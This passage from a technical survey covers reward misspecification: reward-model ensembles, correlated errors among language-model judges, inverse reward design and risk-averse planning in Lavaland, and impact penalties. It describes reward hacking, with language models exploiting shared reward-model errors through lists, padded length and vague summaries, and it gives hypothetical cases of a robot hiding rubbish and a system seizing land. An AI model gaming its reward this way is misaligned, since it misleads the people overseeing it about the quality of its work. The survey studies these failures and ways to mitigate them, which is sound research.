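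Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

In one set of experiments, the system wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. As the number of answers grew, the gold score never fell when the system used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did fall when the system used the mean and the labels were noisy.

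Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from the language model's initial behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The changes in disagreement help explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance between reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The language model trained on the mean had apparently exploited errors that only some reward models made.

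This experiment was well suited to showing the benefits of an ensemble. The labels contained either no mistakes or only random ones, so the reward models could not learn a bias that many human raters share. Results on real preference data are less encouraging.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per task and size. This let them test a suspicion of Gleave and Irving (2022), who had found little benefit from ensembles and thought the shared pretrained model might be the reason.

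The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data from the same source as their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. The preference data had not determined how the models would score the unusual answers that optimization selects.

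Training on comparisons fixes the difference between two answers' scores but not their overall level, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt higher than another does. The lowest or median score across models would then have no clear meaning. To combine the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training that keeps each pair's average score close to zero.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. In the summary task, they chose a better answer than the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in later training and 85.3% for the average single reward model. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which usually worked about as well as the more cautious rules.

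The researchers then looked for habits that every reward model in an ensemble encouraged. They found several:

- A model trained to be helpful gave about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries trained for quality became about twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that can be wrong.

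The ensemble rewarded these habits because its member reward models did. In the Reddit data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but optimization greatly exaggerated the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Optimization moves the language model towards answers where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

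These comparisons may overstate the improvement, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and could have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. When the researchers used a separately trained language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

Ensembles remain the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Some newer work tries to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single network. In *UMM-RM* (2026), Fu and Xue copy parts of a network to make eight "experts", train them on preference data and average their parameters into one reward model. In their tests on a small language model, the versions with four or six active experts generally had higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models.

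Even so, the merged model's gold scores peaked and then fell. All eight experts began as copies of the same parameters and learned from the same preferences, so they could easily share errors. The gold judge was also trained on that preference data. If the data contained a systematic bias, the judge might not have detected a language model that exploited it.

### How many independent opinions?

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so an ensemble that uses them to avoid common pretraining can still err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. One of its datasets covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the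 third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

In a larger dataset, with 349 models and more possible answers to most questions, the matching rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Replacing weak members of an ensemble with stronger ones may therefore make the members less independent.

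Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a badly worded question can lead good models to the same wrong answer, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason that GPT and Claude models made some of the same confident mistakes. All four models it compared were wrong on 6 of 46 difficult science questions, but the sample was small and exploratory, and not all of the overlap was statistically significant.

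Several studies in 2026 measured how correlated errors affect panels of language models that judge answers, using the formula from the table above or a similar one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

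*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones on the main dataset. On two preference datasets, which are closer to judgements of value, they were equivalent to 3.36 and 2.89. Even a unanimous vote from this panel is therefore much weaker evidence than one from ten independent judges would be.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judges, made from various models and prompts, to check product information for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it did better than any of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

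In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of the questions correctly compared with 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. The vote also counted the weakest model as much as the strongest, which may have lowered its accuracy.

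Most of these tests had answers that someone could look up or settle. They show how easily separate models reach the same wrong conclusion, but they don't measure how often models share mistakes about what people value. Those mistakes would be harder to find because there are no known answers to check against for a state of the world that nobody has experienced.

### Measuring shared error from outside

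Afrin and Shihab prove that how much error the hypotheses share cannot be determined from the scores alone. Their proof works for any adjustment h that raises the value of some states, lowers the value of others, and averages zero. If true utility were U + h instead of U, and h were subtracted from every hypothesis's error, all the scores would be exactly the same.

In the valley, for example, the two hypotheses would give the same scores whether or not people cared about the river. The system needs some outside measure of quality, such as a survey of the people who live downstream.

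Errors in an outside measure, such as a survey, can look like error the hypotheses share. Suppose ten hypotheses have independent errors with a variance of 1, so their average has an error variance of 0.1. If the survey adds random noise with a variance of 0.3, comparing the average with the survey gives an apparent error variance of 0.4. The noise doesn't change how much the hypotheses disagree with each other, so someone might conclude that they share a large error when most of the discrepancy came from the survey.

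Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two outside measures. For each state, one can calculate every hypothesis's apparent error against each measure. The covariance between the two sets of apparent errors equals the covariance of the true errors if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the hypotheses' errors.

They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge that was not part of the ensemble. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice because they may share mistakes with each other and with the hypotheses. Similarly, two surveys of the same farmers would not be independent if none of the farmers had ever seen the river.

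### Does uncertainty bound the error?

Some methods assume that the system's uncertainty already reflects how wrong its reward might be. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a method that uses disagreement among several networks that estimate an action's long-term value and disagreement among people who rate the action. The method divides the average estimated value by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement, so an action with a high but disputed value becomes less attractive.

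To justify this, Singha assumes that

expected size of the reward's error ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ),

where σₘ is the disagreement between networks, σₕ is the disagreement between people, and f increases with both.

Shared error makes this assumption hard to satisfy with a useful bound. Suppose every network and every person overrates a certain action by 100 points. Both kinds of disagreement are zero, so the assumption holds only if f(0, 0) is at least 100. Since f is smallest when there is no disagreement, the bound would be at least 100 for every action. It would be true, but it could not rule out a 100-point error for any action.

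Singha also proves that the method's learning process converges. The proof holds for any fixed set of discounts on the reward, whether or not they fall on the actions whose rewards are wrong, so it doesn't support the assumption.

Some of the experiments use small grid worlds, where an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal but can also collect a misleading reward of 4 points at traps. In a grid with three traps, the method reduced visits to them by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. It also reduced trap visits in simpler grids and avoided some suspiciously high scores in simulated walking tasks.

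However, the simulated people make the traps easy to recognize. One of the three people gives much noisier ratings at traps than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2. Given the other two people's settings, the three ratings typically have a standard deviation of about 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 elsewhere. The experiment therefore builds in the connection between human disagreement and misleading rewards that the method assumes.

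Using only disagreement between the networks, the method reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4, and adding the human signal reduced them to about zero. But Singha notes that the networks tend to agree more as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, and that they may reach "spurious agreement" on a misleading reward. The human signal stays high at the traps because the simulation keeps the third person's ratings noisy there.

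Some of the reported results are also hard to interpret. Singha defines the alignment gap as the difference between the return the agent observes and its true return, and reports a gap of 3.2 for the new method. But the returns in the same table are 9.1 and −4.0, which differ by 13.1.

The method could still be useful where people disagree about misleading cases. For instance, some may notice that a robot has hidden the rubbish instead of throwing it away, while others see only a clean room. Singha acknowledges that real feedback also contains biases, and that the method would preserve a bias that people express consistently. In a more demanding experiment, all three simulated people would overrate the traps by the same amount, with no more noise than elsewhere. The human signal would then give the agent no particular reason to avoid the traps.

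## What cautious planning and questions to people can recover

The lava robot's hypotheses gave lava many different weights, and only averaging hid their disagreement. A system like that can avoid plans on which its hypotheses disagree, or ask someone which hypothesis is right. If every hypothesis makes the same mistake, comparing their scores won't reveal it. The system then needs another clue, which people sometimes provide by acting in ways that no hypothesis explains.

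### A reward as evidence about the training map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the lava robot its hypotheses using an early method called *inverse reward design*. The designer checked her reward on a training map, so the robot treats that reward as evidence only of the behaviour she wanted on that map.

Write φ̃(v) for the feature totals that a robot can expect on the training map if it optimizes a reward with weights v. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes v is

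P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ̃(v)) / Σᵤ exp(β w·φ̃(u)),

where the sum covers every reward u she could have written, and β sets how good a designer she is. She is most likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour she values.

Suppose the designer chooses between two rewards. One sends the robot over 12 cells of dirt, and the other sends it over 6 cells of dirt and 3 of grass. The penalty for dirt is one point per cell. The penalty for grass is one point per cell under the first hypothesis and three under the second. The dirt route therefore scores −12 under both hypotheses, while the mixed route scores −9 under the first and −15 under the second. With β at 0.5, the designer would write the reward for the dirt route 18% of the time under the first hypothesis and 82% under the second. If she writes it, a robot that started with even odds raises its probability of the three-point penalty to 82%.

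Her choice has no such effect on the lava weight. The training map has no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every exponent, and P(v | w) is the same whether that weight is −10 or +10. Given the other weights, the probabilities for the lava weight therefore stay the same as in the prior.

Suppose a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and each dirt cell is worth −1. On the test map, the robot can take a 12-cell detour over dirt or a shortcut with six cells of dirt and one of lava. The detour scores −12. The shortcut scores −16, −6 or 4, for an average of −6. A robot that maximizes the average score therefore drives into the lava, while one that maximizes the lowest possible score takes the detour, since −12 is better than −16.

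Computing the sum in the formula exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward. The researchers either sampled a limited number of rewards or used a shortcut, in which the robot treats the designer's reward as if she had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times. Both approaches need explicit planning, so the method is hard to apply to complicated environments.

### Four tests in Lavaland

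Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this cautious robot with one that took the designer's reward literally. They varied what the robots could sense and measured the fraction of runs in which each robot entered at least one lava cell.

In the basic version, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In the second version, it has two sensors, each with separate features for dirt, grass and the target. The sensors always agree in training, but on the test map the first sensor reads lava as the target and the second reads it as grass. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. A hypothesis that relies only on the first sensor and one that relies only on the second explain the training map equally well. Both score a real target at 1, but the first scores lava at 1 and the second scores it at −0.2. The cautious robot therefore prefers the real target, on which both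 sensors agree.

In the last two versions, the robot receives 50 numbers for each cell instead of ready-made terrain features. The numbers are drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants the target to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and has forgotten that lava exists. She either fits a linear reward to 1,000 observations of the three familiar terrains, or trains a classifier to recognize them and assigns rewards to its labels.

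The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both of the simpler versions, and results were similar when the designer fitted her reward to the raw observations. The version with a classifier was much harder for both robots. A classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target must give every lava cell one of those labels, and it has a fair chance of labelling at least one of them a target. The cautious robot also faced a harder inference problem, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a reward that was linear in the raw observations.

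The success on raw observations is the most interesting result, because nobody gave the robot a lava detector. But the robot did not protect itself from something invisible to it. Let d = φ(s) − φ(t) be the difference between the features of two states, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the weights under the value posterior. The variance of the difference between their scores is then

dᵀΣd.

The hypotheses can't disagree about how two states compare if the states look the same to the robot or if every hypothesis ignores the difference between them. Of the three cases of missing weight, a cautious planner can therefore detect only the one in which the hypotheses' weights cancel.

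In Lavaland, lava changes the 50 sensor readings, and the behaviour on the training map leaves many combinations of their weights undetermined. If the readings were the same for lava as for dirt, every hypothesis would score the two alike, and the cautious robot would drive straight across the lava. For caution to help, some hypothesis must also give the new readings a low enough score. Caution did not help in the fertilizer example because all the hypotheses were linear and none curved downwards.

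### How much caution, and compared with what?

If the new terrain were gold worth 10 points, the robot would have the same evidence and take the same detour, scoring −12 points instead of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this problem.

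The amount of caution can also depend on how many hypotheses the robot samples. Suppose the prior for the lava weight is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of ten sampled weights is then about −7.7 on average, and the lowest of a thousand is about −16.2. To avoid one cell of lava, the robot would accept a detour of up to 13 cells with ten samples and up to 22 with a thousand, although nothing about the lava or the designer has changed.

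*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) replaces the lowest score with the average over the worst tail, for example the worst 5% of the posterior. This quantity, called *conditional value at risk*, settles down as the number of samples grows. For the lava weight it is about −10.3. The robot then maximizes

λ × (mean score) + (1 − λ) × (average score in the worst tail),

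where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer sets. With λ at 0, the robot in the example accepts a detour of up to 16 cells. With λ at ½, the shortcut scores about −11.2, which beats the 12-cell detour, and the robot crosses the lava.

Brown and colleagues argue that the right balance between caution and average performance depends on the application. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. They tested the method on a factory machine with four stages of wear, where doing nothing costs little on average but carries a small chance of a very high cost. A planner that maximized average performance never replaced the machine's parts. The most cautious planner always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Intermediate settings gave a lot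 of protection against high costs and reduced average performance only slightly.

This makes caution adjustable, but someone has to know the stakes in advance. A vacuum cleaner set to low caution for unfamiliar floor patterns would be just as incautious about a chemical spill if it were equally uncertain about both.

A cautious planner also needs a baseline to compare its plans with, and the baseline can change which plan it picks. In the lava example, the planner picks the route whose lowest score is highest. If it scores each route by how much better it is than the detour, the detour scores 0 and the shortcut scores −4, 6 or 16, so it takes the detour. If it compares routes with the shortcut instead, the shortcut scores 0 and the detour scores 4, −6 or −16, so it drives through the lava, even though its hypotheses are the same.

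To address this problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average features it would collect on the training map, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. In an unfamiliar environment, ordinary behaviour from training might not be possible. They also found it more reliable to take the lowest score separately for each step than for the whole route. A single sampled hypothesis then does not have to give every type of terrain a low score.

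In one test by Brown and colleagues, a fully cautious robot's route depended on how its return was measured. The robot saw a demonstration that used only white cells, which left it unsure how bad red cells were. A robot that maximized average return took a shortcut through red cells. So did a fully cautious robot that considered its total return, because some of its 2,000 sampled reward functions penalized white cells too, and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When the researchers measured return relative to the demonstrator's, the fully cautious robot avoided red cells altogether.

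### A robot that had never seen mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to a simulated ground vehicle in a village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove the vehicle around a part of the village without mud, keeping almost entirely to asphalt. The researchers then sent it five times to each of three destinations in areas where it could encounter mud.

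The robot considers 64 linear rewards, which give each terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. For each terrain, it measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible weights, on a scale from 0 for certainty to 1 for a uniform spread. If the result is at least 0.99, the robot assumes the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it uses the mean weight. For comparison, a standard method starts every weight at zero and adjusts it to fit the demonstrations. This method leaves mud at zero because the demonstrations contain no mud.

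| Learning method | Weight on grass | Weight on mud | Time in mud, route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Path length, route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.30 | 0 | 31% | 17% | 90% | 267 |
| Bayesian, nearly uniform prior | −0.26 | −0.69 | 21% | 0% | 0% | 436 |
| Bayesian, prior with terrain preferences | −0.69 | −1.25 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 431 |

Both Bayesian versions avoided mud completely on two of the three routes. On the second route, this made the path more than 60% longer. On the third, the version with the nearly uniform prior took a slightly shorter path than the standard method.

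Ellis and colleagues' figures suggest that the low weight on mud came largely from the choice of permitted weights, although they attribute it to the robot's high uncertainty about mud. The measure of spread for mud was 0.981 with one prior and 0.797 with the other, both below the threshold of 0.99, so the rule for uncertain terrain never applied and the robot used the mean. The mean was negative largely because the four permitted weights average −0.5. The nearly uniform prior also rules out giving all three terrains the same weight, so once asphalt has a weight of 1, the average for mud over the remaining candidates is −0.6. If the permitted weights had run from −2 to 2, with asphalt at 2, that average would have been about −0.1.

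The experiment is therefore better evidence for a pessimistic prior than for acting on uncertainty. A pessimistic prior is a sensible precaution when most unfamiliar things are bad, and it works even for a system that maximizes the average. But it needs a feature that represents the unfamiliar thing, and Ellis and colleagues say the same of their own method.

A stricter threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the rule. But with the nearly uniform prior, the rule would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, because the person had driven on so little grass that the robot was almost as unsure about it as about mud. The robot would then have had no reason to prefer a strip of grass to a strip of mud.

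### Behaviour that no hypothesis explains

Caution cannot help the cup-carrying robot, because its hypotheses all leave out distance to the table and so do not disagree about it. Its user can still help by pushing the arm down in a way that none of the hypotheses predicts.

Bobu and colleagues measure this misfit with β, the parameter in the choice model that sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs keeps a joint probability distribution over β and the feature weights. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, high values of β become likely for those weights. If no set does, low values become likely, at which the person's choices look random.

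For example, suppose a hypothesis favours one of two options by one point in each of ten choices. Someone who cares about the features in the hypothesis picks the favoured option all ten times, which is about 630 times as likely with β at 3 as with β at 0. Someone who cares about an unrelated feature picks it about five times, and exactly five is about 5,200 times as likely with β at 0 as with β at 3. The comparison works only if all the weight vectors have the same length (norm), because doubling the weights and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

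Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, the robot assigned high probability to the right weights and to the highest β. A real person's demonstration of the same behaviour also led it to the right weights, with a moderately high β and more uncertainty. The third demonstration, again perfect, was meant to keep the cup away from the person's body, and the robot had no feature for that distance. It spread probability almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated it on the lowest values of β.

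The robot can flag a problem when the most probable β is below a threshold for every list of weights. If it is working with a person, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask for clarification. If it is working on its own and receives only occasional corrections, it might ignore the ones it can't explain. Ignoring them prevents a wrong inference, but when a feature has been left out, it also discards what may be the only sign of the omission. Asking seems much better when a person is available.

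Behaviour can fit badly, and so produce a low β, because the hypotheses omit a feature the teacher cares about or because the teacher is careless. Repeated corrections would help to tell these apart, since a careless person pushes the arm in various directions, while someone who wants the cup near the table keeps pushing it down.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that a robot may explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong features. A larger set of hypotheses makes this more likely. The route planner that considered every possible penalty for unpaved roads matched the drivers' choices exactly, although the penalty it inferred really reflected their enjoyment of the view. Bobu and colleagues expect that only a lot more input can solve this, because each piece may fit some hypothesis but eventually no single hypothesis will fit them all.

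In the planner's case, the extra input would have to come from roads without a view. Using its estimated penalty of 3.5 points per kilometre, the planner predicts that 75% of drivers will choose a 30-minute paved road over a 27-minute road with 2 km unpaved. If neither road has a view, only 43% will. No single penalty fits both groups of trips, so the misfit appears once the planner has seen both.

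Two sources of evidence can expose a problem when they conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices may both be confident, but at least one is wrong. Every hypothesis then makes one of the two observations very unlikely. Rescaling the probabilities in Bayes' rule hides this conflict, so the researchers replace the usual update with methods that fall back on a broader range of hypotheses.

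One of their requirements is that the range include every mixture that takes each feature's weight from either source. This would help the valley if harvest records gave the river a weight of zero and a survey of residents gave it a positive one, because some of the mixtures would then give the river a positive weight. The range should also include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest, an assistant should consider that she may want something in between, and check with her before booking.

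Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the combined hypotheses to preserve behaviour that both sources recommend, so that the robot can do its work. They note that this becomes a problem if both recommend something undesirable. If both sources ignored the river, for example, the system would detect no conflict between them and would have no reason to treat its hypotheses as uncertain.

Flagging a missing feature is also only a small part of the repair, because the robot still has to learn to represent it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a person teaches the robot the feature by guiding its movements, though the robot can learn only features that can be computed from its existing inputs.

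### Asking about the features that teaching missed

A robot can ask more efficient questions when it knows which of its existing features people have taught it badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for these features in how people teach. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may always keep the cup upright but carry it past a laptop at a different distance each time. Either she doesn't care about the laptop, or she was too busy with the cup to think about it.

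We cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person overlooked a feature or didn't care about it. The model multiplies each feature's weight by a separate β, which represents how much attention the person paid to that feature. If either number is zero, the product is zero, so the predictions are the same.

The variation between demonstrations shows which features the robot needs to ask about. The robot first simulates many tasks to learn how much each feature varies when someone controls it and when nobody does. Suppose the distance to the laptop has a standard deviation of 5 cm when someone controls it and 15 cm when nobody does, and the robot observes a standard deviation of 10 cm over ten demonstrations. If the distances are normally distributed, this observation is about 450 times as likely if nobody was controlling the distance. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain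 about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered people's rewards significantly better with such requests than with random ones.

Low variation in a feature is poor evidence of control if the training situation never changed that feature. On a map without lava, the lava count is zero in every demonstration, so its variance is zero. That would look like perfect control if the reference simulations included lava, and would carry no information about lava if they did not.

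The later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups and change the robot's beliefs about each group before it asks anything:

- For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For relevant features that she taught badly, it discards what it learned and starts with no preference for any weight.
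- For features that seem irrelevant to the task, it sets the expected weight to zero and resists moving away from it.

A language model votes ten times on whether each feature is irrelevant, and is told to mark a feature as irrelevant if its importance is unclear. This spares people pointless questions, but it also leads the robot to neglect features that might matter. If all ten votes are for irrelevance, the robot's estimate that the feature's weight is near zero is about as certain as its estimate of a typical well-taught weight.

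The robot then picks the question whose answer it expects to reveal most about the weights. For example, the route planner could start with even odds on its two hypotheses and ask the driver about the choice it first observed. The hypotheses give the paved route probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the planner can expect the answer to provide about 0.28 bits of information. It would need one bit to be certain which hypothesis is correct.

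Questions of this kind can reach situations that the evidence does not cover. If a robot considers lava weights of −10 and +10 equally likely, and people choose as reliably as the driver, asking about two simulated paths that differ by one cell of lava provides about 0.68 bits of information. The robot learns this without going near any lava, and it could learn about a pot of gold just as safely. But the answer is only as good as the person's judgement. A farmer who has never used more than 10 units of fertilizer may know no better than the system what 1,000 units would do.

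In simulation, resetting the beliefs improved performance by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of tasks and badly taught features. When the robot also told the simulated person which features to focus on, it learned about those features quickly, but its overall performance sometimes rose and then fell. Answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

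In the study with people, twelve participants answered ten questions per task. Both the reset beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Participants reported far less physical effort than a separate group who had taught a robot by moving its arm (3.8 compared with 31.7 on a 100-point scale). But the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features and told participants the four goals of the task. The study therefore tested how well the questions worked after a correct diagnosis, not how well the robot could make the diagnosis or whether people would bring up a missing goal.

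The method can't choose questions in order to find such a goal, because it calculates that a question about a feature missing from its list would provide no information. A person might still reveal the missing feature by choosing oddly between movements that the robot shows her for another reason. But the method would treat her choice as evidence about the listed features, and its explanations direct her attention to those. Adding a test for whether the listed features fit her choices would make the odd ones useful, and would be a natural way to combine the two lines of work.

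A feature on the robot's list can hide the absence of another that matters. In a final demonstration, Merker and colleagues had a robot arm carry a knife past a stove, with the distance to the centre of the cooktop as its feature. They note that the arm can pass close to the stove's edge and still be some way from the centre. If two paths have the same distances to the centre but one nearly touches the edge, then by the robot's calculation, asking which is better would provide no information.

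## Limits that need no list of what matters

The robot arm with the knife could stay clear of the stove's edge without a better feature. If it kept to paths people had already guided it along, it would pass the stove about as safely as it did with their guidance, no matter how it measured distance. A limit like this restricts what a system does without changing its hypotheses.

Other limits hold parts of the world fixed, penalize large changes, or end the optimization early. None requires a full list of what people value, but each requires something else that may be just as hard to supply.

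### Holding the river where it is

The proof of Theorem 1 works because the system can get more crops by sacrificing the river. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remove that option in their Proposition 2 by restricting the system to states in which every neglected feature keeps its starting value. The system's proxy scores the remaining features as people would with the neglected features held at those values.

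Suppose the valley starts at (2, 2, 2), with half its budget unspent. The proxy is then a + b + 2, which equals true utility in every permitted state because the river is at 2 in all of them. The river takes 4 units of the budget, leaving 20 for crops and housing, which reach 3.3 each. True utility rises from 6 to 8.6, close to the maximum of 9.

If the system maximizes the posterior mean, 2a + b, under the same restriction, it ends at about (3.7, 2.7, 2), which is worth 8.5. The proposition assumes correct trade-offs among the features in the proxy, but in the valley, wrong trade-offs lose little value once the system can't change the river. The restriction would also keep a bad river at its starting value of, say, −5.

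To keep the river at 2, the system has to know its level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. The requirement is still weaker than realizability, because the system has to measure the river's level but nobody has to say how much the river is worth. The limit therefore helps when every hypothesis gives the river a weight of zero, but only if the system measures its level.

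A fixed level is also a poor target for anything that changes by itself. In a dry year the river would fall anyway, and a system that took the restriction literally would have to pump water into it. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

### Penalizing impact

Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 proposal, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, makes that comparison. It subtracts a large penalty if the likely states of the world differ too much from the likely states without the AI. In principle this covers every feature, but any action changes countless details, such as the positions of air molecules, so someone has to decide which differences count.

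Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure in 2018 that looks at which states the system could still bring about. Their *relative reachability* penalty is

average over states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(current, x)),

where R is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when x takes fewer steps to reach, and the baseline is the state that inaction would have produced. Suppose the valley has ten possible states, four of them with fish in the river, and the system could reach each of those four with R at 0.9. Killing the fish for good lowers R to 0 for all four, which gives a penalty of 0.36. If someone could restock the river quickly, R might fall only to 0.8, and the penalty would be 0.04.

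*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals in place of states. The designer gives the system some auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue, and it pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the most the system could achieve for goal i from then on. The goals can be random. Suppose a plan in the valley would destroy the river permanently, so that c stayed at −10 whatever anyone spent on it. Here is how the plan affects four arbitrary goals.

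| Auxiliary goal | Best attainable after doing nothing | Best attainable after the plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 9.0 | −2.8 | 11.8 |
| c | 4.6 | −10.0 | 14.6 |
| a + b | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| a + b − c | 17.2 | 17.2 | 0 |

The average change is 6.6 points, but moving from (3, 3, 3) to (4, 3, −10) raises the posterior mean by only 2, from 9 to 11, so the system would reject the plan even if it counted each point of penalty as one point of score. None of the goals has to describe what people want. The second gives no weight to crops or housing, and it still protects the river because it depends on something the plan destroys.

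The penalty preserves options, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the river. If the system could restore the river at any time by moving resources back, running the river down to −10 would hardly change how well the system could achieve any goal. The river might then stay foul for as long as the system preferred crops.

Because the formula takes absolute values, it also penalizes gains in ability. If the system seized enough land to double its budget to 48 units, the best attainable value of a + b + c would rise from 9 to 12, and most other goals would benefit too. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not discourage the seizure.

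Alexander Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in 2020. In small grid worlds, random goals were enough to make the agent act cautiously and still complete its task. In larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, a single random goal led the agent to avoid many side effects with a modest loss in performance. The agent in these tests could observe the things it was supposed to leave alone, so the results are good evidence that the method protects features a system measures but doesn't value, and weaker evidence that it protects features the system can't measure.

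Without a river gauge, every auxiliary goal in the valley would depend only on a and b, and the plan would change none of them. If the river irrigated the fields, however, its loss would affect goals about crops.

Impact penalties depend on accurate predictions of consequences rather than on knowledge of values. If a system wrongly predicts that 1,000 units of fertilizer will leave the soil intact, it also predicts that it could still grow anything afterwards, so it calculates no penalty. The penalties give some protection in unvisited regions because they keep the world near the state that inaction would produce, which is usually familiar. During a flood, however, inaction would produce an unfamiliar state, and a strong penalty might prevent a useful response.

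### Staying near visited states

A more direct way to avoid extrapolation is to penalize states that differ from the data. For a linear reward w·φ, a common penalty is proportional to

√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

Here φ lists the features of the state in question, φᵢ lists those of the i-th state in the data, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number representing the prior. This Σ describes the data, unlike the matrix in the formula for disagreement in Lavaland. In a Bayesian linear model with constant noise, the covariance of the weights is proportional to the inverse of Σ. The penalty is small for combinations of features that appear often in the data and large for rare ones.

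Suppose a robot has one feature for each terrain, including lava, and has observed 70 cells of dirt, 30 of grass and none of lava. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.12 for a cell of dirt, 0.18 for grass and 1 for lava. The lava penalty comes entirely from the prior and would be 10 if λ were 0.01.

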